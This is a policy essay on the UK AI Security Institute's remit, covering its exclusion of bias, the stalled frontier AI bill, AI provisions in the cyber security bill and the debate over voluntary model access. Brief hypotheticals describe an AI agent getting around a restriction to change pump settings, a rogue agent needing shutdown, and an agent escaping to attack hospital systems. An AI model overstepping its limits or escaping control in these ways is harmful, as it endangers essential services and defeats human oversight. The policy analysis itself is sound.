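Bias is the only subject that ministers openly excluded. On the day of the announcement, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, objected that they had cut "any attention to bias" from the institute's scope. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he said this could leave unaddressed many harms that the government had promised to tackle through the institute. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that neglecting such risks could turn the public against AI. He was in effect using the ministers' own argument against them, because they had based their case for growth on public trust.

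Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact called the decision a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". He was partly concerned about the data that companies use to train their models. He said that if the government ignored it, the largest internet platforms would make decisions about it without democratic scrutiny.

Defenders of the decision can reply that the institute had never done much work on bias, and the record largely supports them. None of the 25 posts from before the renaming is about bias, and none of the 20 systemic projects mentions bias or discrimination in its title, though one on AI in the public sector might touch on it. AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* describes the institute's work up to 2024 as studying how models could be misused or cause inadvertent harm. Bias is a kind of inadvertent harm, but there is little evidence that staff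 spent much time on it.

Ministers therefore withdrew mostly a plan in February 2025. The immediate loss was smaller than Birtwistle's words suggest, since no team of bias researchers had to stop work. But the institute was only fifteen months old and had not started much of the work it later did well. In 2024 it had published nothing on crime and had no grants for alignment. It built up its work on both subjects once ministers wanted it, and it could have done the same for bias.

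There is also a scientific reason to leave bias out. In the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute said that it looks for social effects closely tied to progress in AI capabilities. Persuasion qualifies because larger models persuade better. Bias may not, since a more capable model is not necessarily more biased, and much simpler software has discriminated against people for years. This is a reasonable way to divide a small team's time. However, it is not the reason Kyle gave, and it does not rule out occasional tests for bias, because more capable models get more responsible jobs, where their biases do more damage.

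### Who else studies bias

A stronger defence is that other bodies already deal with bias. The Equality and Human Rights Commission can enforce Britain's laws against discrimination, and the Information Commissioner's Office can act when an organisation uses personal data unfairly. Ministers have said that such regulators are best placed to oversee AI at the point of use, where they can see how a system affects people.

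These regulators cover part of the problem, because they can investigate an employer or public body whose software discriminates, which the institute cannot do. But they mostly deal with organisations that use AI, and there is no sign that either has arrangements like the institute's for testing frontier models before release. Without such access, a regulator can examine a model only after many organisations have started to rely on it.

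Kyle assigned bias to two science department programmes, neither of which has its own testers. The department was abolished in July 2026, which makes it even harder to say who is now responsible. By then the Alan Turing Institute, another obvious candidate, had been told to concentrate on defence.

Universities can do some of this research. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* reports a survey in which two thirds of respondents trusted AI models for information about health. Academics could study bias in much the same way, using the models that anyone can buy. They would need their own funding, and a company would have less reason to listen to them than to a government tester whose approval it values.

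In 2023 the UK government expected the institute to build on research by the Turing, the Ada Lovelace Institute and several university programmes, and told it to avoid duplicating other people's work. Officials still made biased outputs a priority for testing, so they must have thought that the existing work left a gap. Since February 2025 no minister appears to have given that task to another body with comparable staff, money or access. Other bodies do cover unlawful discrimination by the users of AI, but the claim that they cover bias in the models themselves is weak.

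### A biased benefits system

Suppose a government department uses an advanced model to flag benefit claims that might be fraudulent. The department receives 100,000 honest claims, 90,000 from people with British-sounding names and 10,000 from people with foreign-sounding ones. The model wrongly flags 2 per cent of the first group and 6 per cent of the second. As a result, 1,800 people in the first group and 600 in the second wait weeks for money they are owed.

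An official who checks only the overall error rate, a respectable-looking 2.4 per cent, will not see that people in one group are three times as likely to be held up. If everyone were held up at the larger group's rate, 400 fewer people would face a delay.

The people affected would struggle to discover this because each claimant sees only one late payment, and late payments have many causes. Claimants who complain may get their money sooner, but they would need other people's records to prove a pattern across thousands of cases.

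The department has those records and could find the pattern in an afternoon by comparing the two groups. But someone has to decide to look, and the officials who run the system may have promised savings from it. The equality regulator could investigate if it had grounds for suspicion, but those would probably have to come from a campaigner, a journalist or a member of staff. The company that made the model may never see the claims.

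The institute could have caught part of the problem before the model's release. Its staff could have written a few hundred realistic claims, submitted each one twice with only the name changed, and compared the results. If the foreign-sounding names had produced more warnings, the developer could have corrected the model before any department bought it. That one test would also have protected people dealing with banks, landlords and employers that use the same model, whereas regulators would have to find the fault again in each organisation.

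Such a test would miss biases that came from the department's own practices. If officials had investigated foreign claimants more often in the past, they would have recorded more fraud in that group, and a model trained on those records would repeat the pattern. Departments and regulators would therefore still need to check for such biases even if the institute studied bias again.

The institute's plans came close to covering this case. In its agenda, the institute said that its societal resilience team would focus on the sectors that matter most in people's lives, especially where people cannot control or consent to the AI they encounter. Benefits claimants fit that description. The team's list of risks included unreliable outputs and too much reliance on AI, but not unequal treatment. Since July 2026, the Cabinet Office has been responsible both for the institute and for getting public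 bodies to use AI. The officials who promote these systems and the scientists best able to test them now work for the same department, so asking the scientists to look for bias would take only a ministerial decision.

Harm from the hiring model would be harder to detect than harm from the benefits system. Private employers publish even less than government departments do, and a woman who is turned down may not know that software ranked her. If she suspects discrimination, she can bring a legal claim, but only after she has been rejected.

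### Money to study jobs

Job losses have received more attention than bias. In October 2026 HM Treasury announced £10 million a year for studying AI and jobs, but this was not part of the institute's award. The institute had some grounds for studying the subject. Its agenda had named changes in the labour market as a threat to economic stability, and in February 2026 it had published a pilot study, done with the government's Future of Work Unit, of how much AI speeds up common tasks at work.

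There are good reasons to give the main study to economists, who know more than the institute's model testers about wages, training and regional unemployment. But the institute learns sooner which tasks the next models will be able to perform, so the study will be better if the economists can use the institute's unpublished results.

The jobs study costs £10 million a year, a sixth of the institute's £60 million annual budget before the October increase. Ministers could therefore find substantial money for a social harm outside the security framing. They had an obvious political reason to do so, because workers were worried about losing their jobs to AI. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described British legislators that month as caught between preventing a future catastrophe and dealing with harm that AI was already doing. People who fear for their jobs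 can press their MPs to deal with present harm, but people whom a model has ranked lower usually cannot, because they do not know that it has happened.

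## Binding rules in Parliament and the argument over access

The institute cannot make a developer correct a dangerous fault it finds in a model. That would require binding rules, which Labour promised in 2024 but had not put before Parliament by December 2026. Ministers have instead added some AI measures to a cyber security bill. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, argues that if Britain goes further, it could lose access to the models it wants to make safe.

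### The missing bill

Labour's promise covered only the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Leading companies had already made voluntary commitments, including one to restrict development if the risks became unacceptable. Peter Kyle said that Labour would make these commitments mandatory, according to the campaign group ControlAI. The plan was modest because it would have required little that the companies had not already offered.

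Ministers repeated the intention in January 2025 but left it out of everything they published about the renaming a month later. They then began telling MPs that existing regulators were best placed to oversee AI, without ever announcing that they had dropped the plan.

After Andy Burnham became prime minister, Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, to ask about regulation. In a reply dated 23 September, Narayan (2026) called the "safety and security of the British people" the government's overriding priority. He said ministers were keeping every potential intervention under consideration, but he did not promise a bill. He also confirmed that he had not written to his Cabinet colleagues about AI regulation the week before, which suggests that Byrne had heard otherwise.

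Narayan was blunter at Labour's conference. Breese reports that he refused to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", arguing that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that could outmanoeuvre human control. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build one, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. John Buyers, of the law firm CMS, thought this overstated the law. Copyright owners can sue a developer who trains a model on their work without a licence, but the law does not ban training itself.

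Narayan's argument also has little bearing on models from abroad. Breese recounts that the photo agency Getty Images sued the AI company Stability AI in the British courts but dropped its claim about training because it accepted there was no evidence that the training happened in Britain. Almost every model the institute tests comes from a foreign developer. Even if Narayan were right about copyright, his argument would not explain why Britain needs no rules for those models.

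Burnham gave another reason on 30 November, when the Liaison Committee asked about an AI bill. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), he wanted countries to agree on common principles before Britain passed further laws. He hopes to secure that agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027, more than three years after Labour's promise, and has set no date for a bill. He accepted that AI might develop fast enough to require some safeguards before the summit.

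### AI measures in the cyber bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would update the rules that protect the computer systems behind essential services such as hospitals and utilities. It would also cover data centres and companies that run other organisations' computers. The bill has been in development for more than five years (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*), so work on it began well before the institute existed. Regulated organisations would have to send a first notice within 24 hours of discovering a serious incident and a fuller report within 72 hours (Business Quarter, 2026, *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges*). Both would go to the relevant regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre.

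The government did not design the bill to regulate AI. In the Commons debate published by Parallel Parliament as *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Debate*, Narayan defended the bill's "tight" scope by saying that it should cover services whose failure would endanger lives. He also praised the institute's understanding of the risk from AI agents. In effect, he offered the institute's expertise as part of the answer to a danger that the bill did not directly address.

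Other MPs wanted the bill to address it. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026) records an amendment that Ben Spencer, a Conservative shadow minister, moved in February 2026. It would have required organisations reporting an incident to say whether an autonomous or adaptive AI system had failed in a way new to their sector, even if someone had prevented the harm. *Alex Sobel's amendment*, from a Labour MP, went further, proposing that regulations could give ministers "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of data centres, or of the AI systems in them, during an emergency. Such a shutdown might have stopped a rogue agent running on computers in Britain, but not one running in the United States.

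Eight months after Spencer's amendment, ministers took up a similar idea. On 12 October the Cabinet Office said it would explore using the bill to protect essential services from AI risks, including loss of control, and look at how organisations could report serious AI incidents and near misses. "We will legislate wherever necessary," Narayan said. This differed sharply from the earlier refusal to do a bill for its own sake, though he was now talking about changes to an existing bill.

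The government tabled its own amendment a week later, on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way for the government to understand how AI cyber incidents happen and stop them recurring. Ministers would then consult industry and set out the details in secondary legislation (rules they make under powers in an act).

Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, gives a much more alarming account of the same clause. On this reading, ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to test their own models, and penalise those that refused. A developer, even a foreign one, could fall under the bill as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre used its model.

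The two descriptions are compatible, because a power to make rules later can support either modest or demanding rules. Smith's complaint about scrutiny is harder to dismiss, because the government introduced the clause at the last stage when Parliament could make substantial amendments, and Smith expected only one day of real debate on it. Those who want binding rules also have reason to be uneasy, since a future minister could leave the power unused.

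A water company might use an American model to run an agent that schedules repairs. If the agent got around a restriction and changed the settings on a pump, the company might have to report it even if an engineer noticed before anyone lost water, because the bill already extends reporting to some significant incidents that cause no immediate disruption. The October plan would make it clearer that near misses involving AI count, and the new clause might let the government demand information or tests from the developer. The biased hiring model would remain outside the scheme, because most employers do not run essential services and ranking women lower is not a cyber incident.

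By early December the bill was close to becoming law. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to examine the Commons' changes on 7 December. Burnham told the Liaison Committee that the bill offered ways to add further requirements, which suggests the power in the October clause had survived. He acknowledged that the bill did not deal fully with the wider problems of AI.

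### What the Commons committee wanted

MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, who scrutinise Reynolds's department, published their proposals on 18 November. They identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. The last column of the table compares these gaps with the October plans for the cyber bill, including Smith's broader reading of the clause.

| Gap | What the committee found missing | In the cyber bill plans? |
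|---|---|---|
| Acceptable risk | A definition of the harms and risks that society will not accept | No |
| Access to models | A legal power to obtain them | Partly, for suppliers to essential services |
| Verification | Independent checks on companies' safety claims | Partly, for the same suppliers |
| Internal use | Controls on models that companies train and use before release | No |
| Evidence before release | Proof of safety before a model goes on sale | No |
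| Incident reporting | A legal duty to report | Yes, where essential services are affected |
| Power to stop | A power to restrict or halt a model's use | Penalties for refusing to cooperate, at most |
| Irreversible release | Safeguards for models that nobody can recall | No |
| Liability | Ways for people who suffer harm to obtain redress | No |
| Whistleblowers | Better protection for people who report dangers | No |

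The committee called the institute's voluntary work invaluable and did not want to replace it. It wanted ministers to protect companies' cooperation and the institute's ability to attract talent. But it objected that cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the state and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The September interruption had shown how easily access before release could fail.

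The third of these is a weakness even when access is perfect. Suppose the institute tests a model for a month, concludes that criminals could use it to attack hospitals, and asks the developer to wait. The developer's staff disagree, and the developer launches the model on schedule. Despite early access, skilled testers and a clear result, the institute has no legal way to delay the launch. A minister who wanted to intervene would also have to rely on persuasion.

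The committee proposed closing the gaps with several kinds of law, including a general duty on developers to prevent harm, criminal penalties for misuse, and digital rights that people could enforce. It also wanted to pursue an international convention alongside domestic law, whereas Burnham wants the international agreement first.

### Reynolds's case against a law

Reynolds made his argument on the BBC on 6 December. The day before, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, had called on developers to let independent researchers examine advanced models before releasing them commercially. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that she wanted this evaluation to become an established requirement, as safety assessment is for aircraft and medicines.

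Reynolds opposed making it a legal duty. He worried that Britain might legislate and find it had "lost access to the frontier models" (Constantin, 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*). He said the most advanced models came first from the United States and, after a delay, from China. He added that this was "not something any one country could pass a law for" (Faisal, 2026, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*), and that removing the risks was "not as easy" as passing a law (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

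According to The Guardian, as Constantin recounts, officials also fear that the institute could lose early access to American AI tools if Britain creates a new regulator. They argue that the institute needs to see models early, that it sees them because developers agree, and that a developer facing new legal duties may stop agreeing. They conclude that Britain should not legislate alone.

Reynolds and the officials were talking about different kinds of access. Reynolds meant Britain's access to the technology, which hospitals and businesses need both to use it and to defend themselves against attackers. The officials meant the access of a few scientists who receive models before release, often with the safeguards switched off. A company could sell its model throughout Britain but give the institute no early access, or let the institute test a model that it had decided not to sell in Britain.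 A law could affect the two kinds of access differently, so evidence about one is only partial evidence about the other.

Reynolds also gave one answer to two demands, one to slow the development of AI and the other to require testing before models are sold in Britain. On the same programme, Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, called for a pause in training. Britain plainly cannot impose a pause alone, because the companies would carry on elsewhere, but it could require testing without stopping development in other countries. The race between the United States and China, which Reynolds also cited, is therefore a strong objection to a British pause but a weaker one to British testing.

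### How much the institute's access would be at risk

The institute does need early access, since without it staff would learn about faults in the leading closed models only after their release. However, several of the committee's proposals don't depend on early access. Whistleblowers can report a danger even if the institute hasn't seen the model, and a court can award compensation after the harm is done. If officials are right about testing, that is a reason to be careful with a testing law, but not a reason to oppose laws on whistleblowing or compensation, unless they expect companies to retaliate against those laws too.

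The institute's access depends on consent, but the White House's request in September showed that the developer's consent is not enough. Britain had no frontier AI law at the time for the companies or the American government to object to, so avoiding legislation had not made that access secure.

A British law might not have secured access either. If the US government told an American company to withhold a model and British law required the company to give the institute access, the company would probably obey its own government. It could then comply with British law only by keeping the model off the British market. But the loss of British customers would give it a commercial reason to press the US government to allow access. Under a voluntary system, it can refuse the institute access without losing those customers.

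The remaining premise, that a law could end the developers' consent, is the hardest to test, but a rough calculation with invented figures shows why officials might be cautious. Suppose developers launch ten important models a year and give the institute early access to nine. A law could raise this to ten if every developer complied. If the alternative were that every developer withdrew, the law would increase the expected number only if the chance of withdrawal was below 10 per cent. If the worst outcome were losing two of the nine models, the law would increase the expected number at any chance below a third. The benefit of a law therefore depends on how companies would react, and is smaller when voluntary cooperation is working well.

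The calculation leaves out what happens after a test, and including it would strengthen the case for legislation. A law could require a developer to correct a fault, so testing seven models under binding rules might be worth more than testing nine on which the institute can only advise. That depends on how often companies ignore the advice, and there is too little public evidence to tell.

The cyber bill offers a small test of the officials' fear that compulsion would drive the companies away. Ministers tabled a clause on 19 October that, on Smith's reading, would let them inspect foreign developers and order tests. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.2 the following month, after giving the institute a pre-release version to test. In December, OpenAI did not stop the institute from publishing awkward results about its models. So neither company publicly broke off cooperation over the proposed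 powers. This is weak evidence, because Anthropic may have handed over the model before it knew about the clause, and the power was not yet in force. Still, it counts against the idea that any move towards compulsion would make the companies leave.

It is also awkward for Reynolds. If a British legal power over foreign developers is likely to end Britain's access, his government took that risk in October. If a limited power is acceptable, Reynolds's argument leaves open how far ministers can extend it before they endanger that access.

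### Terms of sale in Britain

According to Constantin, Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Parliament does not control what a company builds in California, but it can decide what that company may offer to British customers, just as it requires cars and medicines to meet British requirements wherever their makers are based. Metreweli's comparison with aircraft and medicines supports the same argument, since most countries import and regulate both.

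This answers the claim that no single country could pass such a law, but not the fear that a company would decide not to sell. A car maker that avoids Britain loses some sales, and British drivers buy other cars. But only a few companies make the most capable AI models, and an organisation that could not buy them might have to defend itself with weaker tools than its attackers use. Smith gives the example of OpenAI's tools, which had just discovered a flaw in PHP, a programming language that experts believe about 70 per cent of websites use.

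The closest evidence on whether companies would leave comes from the European Union. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, companies had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the EU. The gap was four percentage points, even though the EU had passed a general AI law and Britain had not.

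Both sides can cite these figures. Britain's 7 per cent shows that avoiding an AI law does not guarantee prompt access, since companies may also worry about data protection or online safety rules. But Smith reads it as evidence that regulation is already keeping models from British users. The count also combines models that arrived a little late with models that never arrived, and a week's delay matters much less to a hospital than never getting the model.

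More importantly, the figures do not cover the period since August 2026, when the EU gained the power to enforce its rules on the developers of general-purpose models. Companies may have been willing to sell in Europe because they did not yet fear a penalty. Four months is too short to settle this, since a developer may wait to see how strictly officials apply the rules before changing its plans. The EU also has more than six times Britain's population, and a company might accept conditions for that market that it would refuse for Britain's. Britain could best reduce this risk by asking for evidence that companies already have to prepare for the EU, so that complying with British law would cost them little extra.

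Byrne's approach has gaps even if every company stays. A developer could satisfy a British testing rule by launching in the United States first and delaying its British launch. The institute would then see the model only after foreign criminals could use it against British customers. A rule about sales would also be hard to apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download free from abroad. It would not cover models that developers use only internally, which the institute's directors warned about in November. An international agreement could deal with these cases better, so Burnham has good reasons to seek one, but they do not show that Britain should wait for it before setting terms for the models that companies sell there.

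### Keeping the tester apart from the regulator

How much a law endangers the institute's access may depend on who enforces it. ControlAI proposed making the institute itself an independent regulator, with authority to set and enforce safety standards for frontier models. The institute's staff already understand the models, so the government would not have to hire a second team from the same small pool of specialists. But developers would be giving access to their unreleased models to a body that could punish them, and their lawyers might advise them to hand over only what the law required.

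The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's legislative strategy for AI right* took the opposite view, recommending that ministers make AISI an independent technical body that would improve the science of testing and support outside assessments of developers' safety practices, but would not regulate. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's report is closer to this position than to ControlAI's proposal. The MPs wanted to protect the institute's voluntary relationships and leave decisions about acceptable risk to a government accountable to Parliament. This implies that someone other than the institute should enforce the rules.

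The officials in The Guardian's account were worried about this kind of regulator. Developers might suspect that anything the institute found would soon reach the regulator, and separate offices would not remove that suspicion. British aviation has dealt with a similar problem by having the Air Accidents Investigation Branch look for the causes of accidents without assigning blame, while the Civil Aviation Authority regulates airlines. Pilots and manufacturers have more reason to be open with investigators who are not trying to punish them. Parliament could give the institute a comparable position by limiting what it may pass on, except in cases of serious danger.

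Under such a limit, the regulator would sometimes be unaware of a fault that the institute had found, and the public might ask why the state had known and done nothing. The exception for serious danger would therefore have to cover the most important findings. Developers would most want to keep those same findings quiet, so separation could reduce the conflict between access and enforcement but not eliminate it.

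### Whether the framing weakened the case for rules

When companies share models voluntarily, ministers can argue that a law compelling access would put that arrangement at risk. MPs who want a law can point to the models companies withhold as evidence that voluntary access is unreliable. As the institute's tests become more useful to the National Cyber Security Centre and others, the government has more to lose by upsetting the companies that supply the models. To that extent, the institute's success has made ministers more cautious about legislating.

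The security framing did not necessarily cause this. Rishi Sunak's government built the institute on voluntary access in 2023, and Britain would depend on American developers whatever the institute was called. Days before he announced the new name, Kyle was still talking about compulsory testing, so he was not treating security as a reason to avoid compulsion.

Some of the strongest arguments for regulation since then have been about security. Metreweli made hers as the head of an intelligence service, asking for independent testing of both open-weight models and those sold by their developers. She contrasted the more than £2 trillion that the world spends on AI each year with the institute's £80 million, a ratio of about 25,000 to 1, though most of the larger sum pays for work unrelated to safety. It is unclear from reports of her speech whether she wanted a legal duty or a firm expectation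 that developers would follow, so she should not be counted as a supporter of every rule that Reynolds rejected.

Peers on the Lords National Resilience Committee were more explicit about legislation. In mid-November, Martin reports, they said the government appeared "complacent" about attacks from Russia, China and Iran, and urged ministers to widen cyber security regulation and give regulators the resources to enforce it. Their report was about cyber security in general, not frontier AI, but it shows politicians treating a security threat as a reason for more binding rules on private organisations.

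Growth is also used to argue both for and against regulation. Reynolds fears that regulation would keep useful technology out of Britain. The Commons committee argued that people will not adopt AI unless they trust it, and that recent incidents have damaged that trust. It cited estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to growth in labour productivity, worth up to £38 billion in extra annual output. By the same calculation, the lower estimate would be worth about £12 billion. MPs also hoped that Britain could sell AI testing services abroad. They were already interested in growth at a July hearing, where Byrne began by asking Narayan about different countries' models of AI growth (House of Commons, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026, transcript).

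Ministers had made the trust argument for the institute since 2023. If they believe that testing produces trust and trust produces growth, they have reason to ensure that every important model is tested, including those from companies that would prefer not to cooperate. Reynolds could reply that a tested model does nothing for growth if nobody in Britain can buy it. The growth framing cannot settle this disagreement, which depends on how companies would respond to a law.

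Ministers' changing explanations are another reason to doubt that the framing caused the delay to binding rules. Since 2025 they have said that existing regulators can do the work, that copyright law already prevents the worst outcome, that other countries must agree first, and that Britain might lose its access if it passed a law. These reasons are compatible, but only the last depends much on the institute. A wish to avoid a dispute with American companies or Washington would explain the delay at least as well, though no minister has given that reason.

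The framing seems to have had more influence on which rules Britain is getting. In February Spencer's proposal on AI failures was an opposition amendment to a cyber security bill, and by October ministers were working on something similar. They could fit loss of control into that bill because an agent that escapes can attack a hospital's computers. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights had asked for a much broader AI law, with stronger independent oversight and duties that matched the risks of different systems. The government responded on 20 November by emphasising the role of existing specialist regulators. Ministers had given the same answer about frontier AI in 2025, before they began to address some of it through the cyber security bill.
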